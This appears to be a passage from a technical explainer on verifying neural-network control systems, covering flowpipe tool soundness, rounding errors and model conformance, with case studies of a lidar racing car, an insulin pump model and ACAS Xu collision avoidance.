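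The problem statement probably also contains a unit error. It includes advisories to climb or descend at 1,500 ft/s, which is faster than sound. The intended figure is almost certainly 1,500 ft/min, or 25 ft/s. The difference matters because the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft complies with a repeated advisory. An aircraft descending at 28.5 ft/s already complies with the lower figure but could not reach the higher one within the ten seconds of the analysis. A reviewer would have to check each tool's code to see which figure it uses.

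Sometimes a tool cannot represent part of the model. JuliaReach, for example, treats disturbances as constants, so its proof for the wheeled-vehicle problem does not cover an acceleration error that changes during the run. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes a larger compromise, made because CORA could not handle the drone's full equations of motion. The computed sets grew uncontrollably unless the time steps were as short as 0.01 s, and some runs took over eight hours even though the researchers had split the initial set.

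Mistakes are also common in the scaling of a network's inputs and outputs. In the competition's TORA problem, the analyst has to subtract 10 from the output of one network and multiply the output of the other two by 11. For the wheeled vehicle, the analyst has to subtract 20. The drone researchers had to add the scaling to their network as extra layers before CORA could analyse it. A simple test is to feed a few dozen states to both the verification model and the deployed controller and compare the commands.

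### Is the tool sound in practice?

A published soundness proof covers an algorithm, but the program that implements it can still contain mistakes. In their 2023 comparison, Wang and colleagues found problems in two of their test cases for CORA. On a quadrotor with 12 state variables, simulated trajectories left the computed sets, so the sets were not over-approximations. On the other, smaller problem, even CORA's simulations disagreed with those of the other tools, which suggests that CORA was solving a different problem, perhaps because of an error in the model file.

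Wang and colleagues do not identify the cause in either case. The CORA team now plots simulations over the computed sets for most competition problems, including a quadrotor of the same size, and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict as CORA on that quadrotor. These checks are reassuring about the current version of CORA, but they do not show that anyone found and fixed the earlier faults.

Overlaying simulations on the flowpipe is enough to expose a fault like the one on the quadrotor, since a single simulated state clearly outside the flowpipe means something is wrong. If the analyst simulates only with CORA, this check could miss a fault like the other one, because the simulations would be wrong too. The simulations should therefore come from separate code, ideally the simulator that engineers used to design the controller.

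A second tool helps most if it shares little with the first. NNV uses CORA for nonlinear plants, so a fault in CORA's plant solver would affect both. CORA and JuliaReach have separate plant solvers and network analyses, but both could still return the same wrong answer if the analyst made the same mistake in both models. Testing a property known to be false also helps. If the analyst moves the unsafe set onto a simulated trajectory and the tool still returns "verified", its original result shouldn't be relied on.

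Althoff and colleagues advise users to run CORA's standard tests, which take about five minutes, after every update of CORA or MATLAB. The neural network functions have their own test suite.

### Rounding errors

Computers store most real numbers only approximately. Double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶ again. If a tool rounds an upper bound down, even slightly, the flowpipe may miss a state that the system can reach.

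To guard against rounding errors, a tool can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, as Flow* and JuliaReach's plant solver do in their interval arithmetic. CORA runs in MATLAB, which rounds to the nearest representable number by default. When CORA checks whether one set lies inside another, the user can set a tolerance to offset rounding errors. A larger tolerance makes the check more lenient, so CORA may accept points just outside the boundary. An analyst who sets a tolerance should shrink the target set by at least the same amount.

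A proof usually treats the network as an exact function of real numbers, but the deployed network also rounds. The chip may compute with only seven digits, and adding the same terms in a different order can change the last digit. Widening each command by a small interval covers this difference.

Whether rounding error matters depends on the margin between the flowpipe and the unsafe set. An error of 10⁻¹² is irrelevant if a car stays a metre further back than it has to, but it could change the result if the flowpipe only just clears the unsafe set. A sensible precaution is to enlarge the unsafe set by much more than any plausible rounding error and check the property again.

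The strongest protection comes from a solver whose correctness has been proved in a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. The proof can cover rounding errors as well as programming mistakes. Fabian Immler built such a solver for differential equations in the proof assistant Isabelle. The theorem prover KeYmaera X offers a related safeguard. A small core program checks each step of its proofs, so a fault elsewhere in the software cannot produce a false theorem.

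### Does the model match the machine?

Many benchmark models are not meant to describe a particular machine. In the competition's airplane model, for example, the mass, moments of inertia and gravity all equal 1. For a real machine, an analyst can test the model against measured runs by checking reachset conformance, which requires every measurement to lie inside the model's reachable set for the same starting state and inputs. If some measurements lie outside, the analyst enlarges the model's disturbance until they all fit.

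Suppose the model is dx/dt = −x + w, where w is an unknown disturbance between −W and W. From x = 1, the model without disturbance predicts 0.607 after half a second, but a sensor on the real machine reads 0.64. A constant disturbance w adds 0.393w over that time, so W must be at least 0.085 to explain the difference. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.01, W = 0.06 is enough. The analyst repeats this for every measurement, keeps the largest W and runs the verification with it.

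CORA has commands for testing conformance (`isconform`) and for establishing it (`conform`), and the 2026 version can also identify a model from data. Conformance depends on a finite number of test runs, so a later run may require a larger disturbance in the model than any earlier run did. The tests should therefore include the conditions in which the model is most likely to be wrong, such as a worn tyre or a nearly empty battery.

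### A racing car with a laser scanner

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tested verified controllers on a real small-scale autonomous racing car. A neural network steers the car through hallways using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. The car starts within a strip 20 cm wide, runs at constant throttle up to about 2.4 m/s and makes one right-angle turn. The property to verify is that the car stays at least 0.3 m from the walls for 7 s.

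"Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network ..." used Verisig and found the car's lidar sensor harder to analyse than the network, which accounted for only about a tenth of the running time. Each lidar ray can hit one of up to four walls, so a small uncertainty about the car's position produces several cases to follow. A full scan has 1,081 rays, but most of the controllers used 21. The strip of possible starting positions was split into 100 pieces, and with 21 rays Verisig took 1 to 2.5 hours per piece on average. With 41 rays, 2 of the pieces did not finish within 24 hours.

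Verisig verified 7 of the 12 controllers with 21 rays. Ivanov and colleagues then ran all 12 controllers ten times each in a real hallway of the same dimensions, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then without the covers. The table groups their results by how difficult the verification was.

| Verification | Controllers | Safe runs with covers | Safe runs without covers |
|---|---|---|---|
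| Succeeded with pieces 0.5 cm wide | 5 | 46 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Succeeded only with pieces 0.2 cm wide | 2 | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Did not succeed | 5 | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall, which is easier than keeping 0.3 m away. With the covers on, the unverified controllers were safe in 90 per cent of runs and the verified ones in 91 per cent. These figures don't really support the conclusion by Ivanov and colleagues that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the covers are on.

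One verified controller had nine safe runs when reflective surfaces were covered and none when they were uncovered. When a beam hits a reflective surface, the car may receive a reading as if there were no obstacle. The sensor model did not include such readings, so the proof did not apply to them.

The difficulty of the proof was more informative than the verdict. The controllers that Verisig could verify only in very small pieces crashed in 18 of 20 runs, and simulations suggest that such networks react strongly to small changes in their inputs. However, all five controllers in the first row were trained with one algorithm and both in the second row with another, so the algorithm may explain the difference.

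Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the crashes in simulation by removing five rays around the turn. The share of safe runs then ranged from 24 to 83 per cent across the four controllers they show. They could not train a controller that tolerated the fault. Engineers can simulate known sensor faults this way before deploying a controller, even if the verification tool cannot include them in the proof.

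### Insulin overnight

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) uses Flow* to analyse an automatic insulin pump. The controller is a set of switching rules, not a neural network, but the case shows how much a proof can depend on the plant model.

The patient starts with a blood glucose between 120 and 160 mg/dl, eats a meal with 50 to 90 g of carbohydrates, and eats nothing more for 12 hours. The sensor can be wrong by up to 10 mg/dl at any time, and the pump switches between five insulin rates. Glucose must stay between 70 and 300 mg/dl throughout and must not exceed 180 mg/dl in the last two hours. Chen and colleagues adapted Flow* to handle the many timed switches, and each run then took less than half an hour.

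The original equations for digestion slowed the analysis, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with a simpler formula fitted to simulations. For a meal of D grams, the formula's error in the rate at which glucose enters the blood is at most about 0.03D. The rate peaks at only about 0.10D, so the error could be nearly 30 per cent of the peak, although Chen and colleagues consider it tiny.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a formal treatment would add an interval to cover the difference between the original equations and the simpler formula, and would prove that the interval is wide enough. They leave it out because the original equations themselves only approximate laboratory measurements. But that additional error is a reason to use a wider interval. Without one, their analysis strictly applies only to the simpler formula.

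The model also omits exercise, long fasting and the hormone glucagon, which raises blood glucose. It uses one published set of patient parameters, so a proof covers a single virtual patient. To cover a group of patients, an analyst would have to enter the parameters as ranges or repeat the analysis for each person. The analysis assumes that the sensor is off by at most 10 mg/dl, but a faulty or badly calibrated sensor can be off by much more.

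### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu advises an unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its original design used a large lookup table, which a later proposal compressed about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks. Many researchers have proved properties of the individual networks, for example that they command a turn when an intruder approaches from straight ahead. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined whether the closed loop avoids collisions. They made the favourable assumptions of perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

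Their method works backwards from the collisions:

1. Take all states in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 ft apart horizontally, and divide them into about 1.27 million cells.
2. For each cell, compute exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier states to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and keep the points where it gives the command that leads to the collision.
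4. Repeat until no points remain or the path leads back to a distance of more than 60,760 ft, where the system is not yet active.
5. If a path does lead back that far, replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding.

This usually produced a real collision within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it when the system turned it back into that path.

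Random simulation was much less reliable. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million encounters, as many as an earlier evaluation of the networks had used. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but 0.07 when altitudes changed, so most of those batches contained none.

Bak and Tran also proved safety when the aircraft itself flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, which took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They found a collision in the original system at 964 ft/s, just below this range.

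Bak and Tran's proof applies to networks with rounded inputs, not to the original ones, and it checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 ft/s each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 ft in that time, while the collision zone is only 1,000 ft wide, so they could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets, as flowpipe tools do.

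### Cameras

A flowpipe tool needs a formula for everything between the plant and the network, and there is no simple formula for what a camera will see. The usual workaround is to treat the camera's position estimate as the true position plus a bounded error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s using a camera on its wing, and for a rover steered by a neural network.

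For every state, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes how close the worst possible errors could bring the system to failure before the time horizon. Lin and colleagues propose using a network verifier to bound a neural controller's commands at each state separately. Passing these ranges causes less trouble here than in a flowpipe computation, because each range covers the camera's error at one state rather than across a whole set of states. However, standard solvers use a grid of states, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

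Lin and colleagues point out that an analyst can always choose an error bound large enough to cover every error that occurs in use, although a larger bound makes the results more conservative. It is hard to know how large the bound must be. In the racing car, a reflected beam made a nearby wall appear out of range. A bound that covered this error would have to allow almost any reading, and the proof would probably fail.

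### Events outside the proof

The cruise-control proof assumes that the front car brakes with a command of exactly −2, so it does not apply if the front car brakes harder or if a third car cuts in. Some such gaps are easy to close. For example, the analyst can enter the braking command as a range, although this widens the flowpipe.

An analyst can sometimes extend a flowpipe proof to all time, much as SpaceEx does when it reaches a fixpoint. If the computed set at the end of some control period lies inside the initial set, and the model does not depend on time, the same analysis applies again from there, so the property holds indefinitely. This can work for a system that settles around a fixed point, but not for a single manoeuvre such as emergency braking.

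A theorem prover can cover an unlimited time horizon directly. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a highway avoids collisions even if its reaction time and braking force vary, however long the trip lasts. They modeled a single lane with cars ahead and behind. They also found inconsistencies between the written specification and the simulation environment, and after trying to fix these inconsistencies, they still found many counterexamples.

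They suggest their approach as a basis for runtime monitoring and shielding, in which a separate program checks each command and replaces it if it is unsafe. A monitor can also check the assumptions of a flowpipe proof while the car drives. For instance, if the front car brakes harder than the proof assumes, the monitor can switch to a simple emergency controller.

### Evidence for certification

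The aviation standard DO-333, published in 2011, describes how developers can use formal proofs as evidence for flight software, but it predates neural network controllers. Bak and Tran suggest that rounding a network's inputs could be attractive for certification. The network then behaves like a large lookup table, and an analyst can check every entry by running the network, whatever its size or type. Rounding usually makes the controller perform slightly worse.

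Chen and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved the insulin model they started from as a replacement for animal trials. Developers use such models to simulate virtual patients, so the approval does not mean the agency would accept a flowpipe proof based on a simplified version of the model.

A proof can rule out collisions that the usual simulation evidence cannot. Evaluations of collision avoidance systems often compare the number of near-collisions with and without the system over many simulated encounters. A system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it, as Bak and Tran's example of the faster intruder shows.
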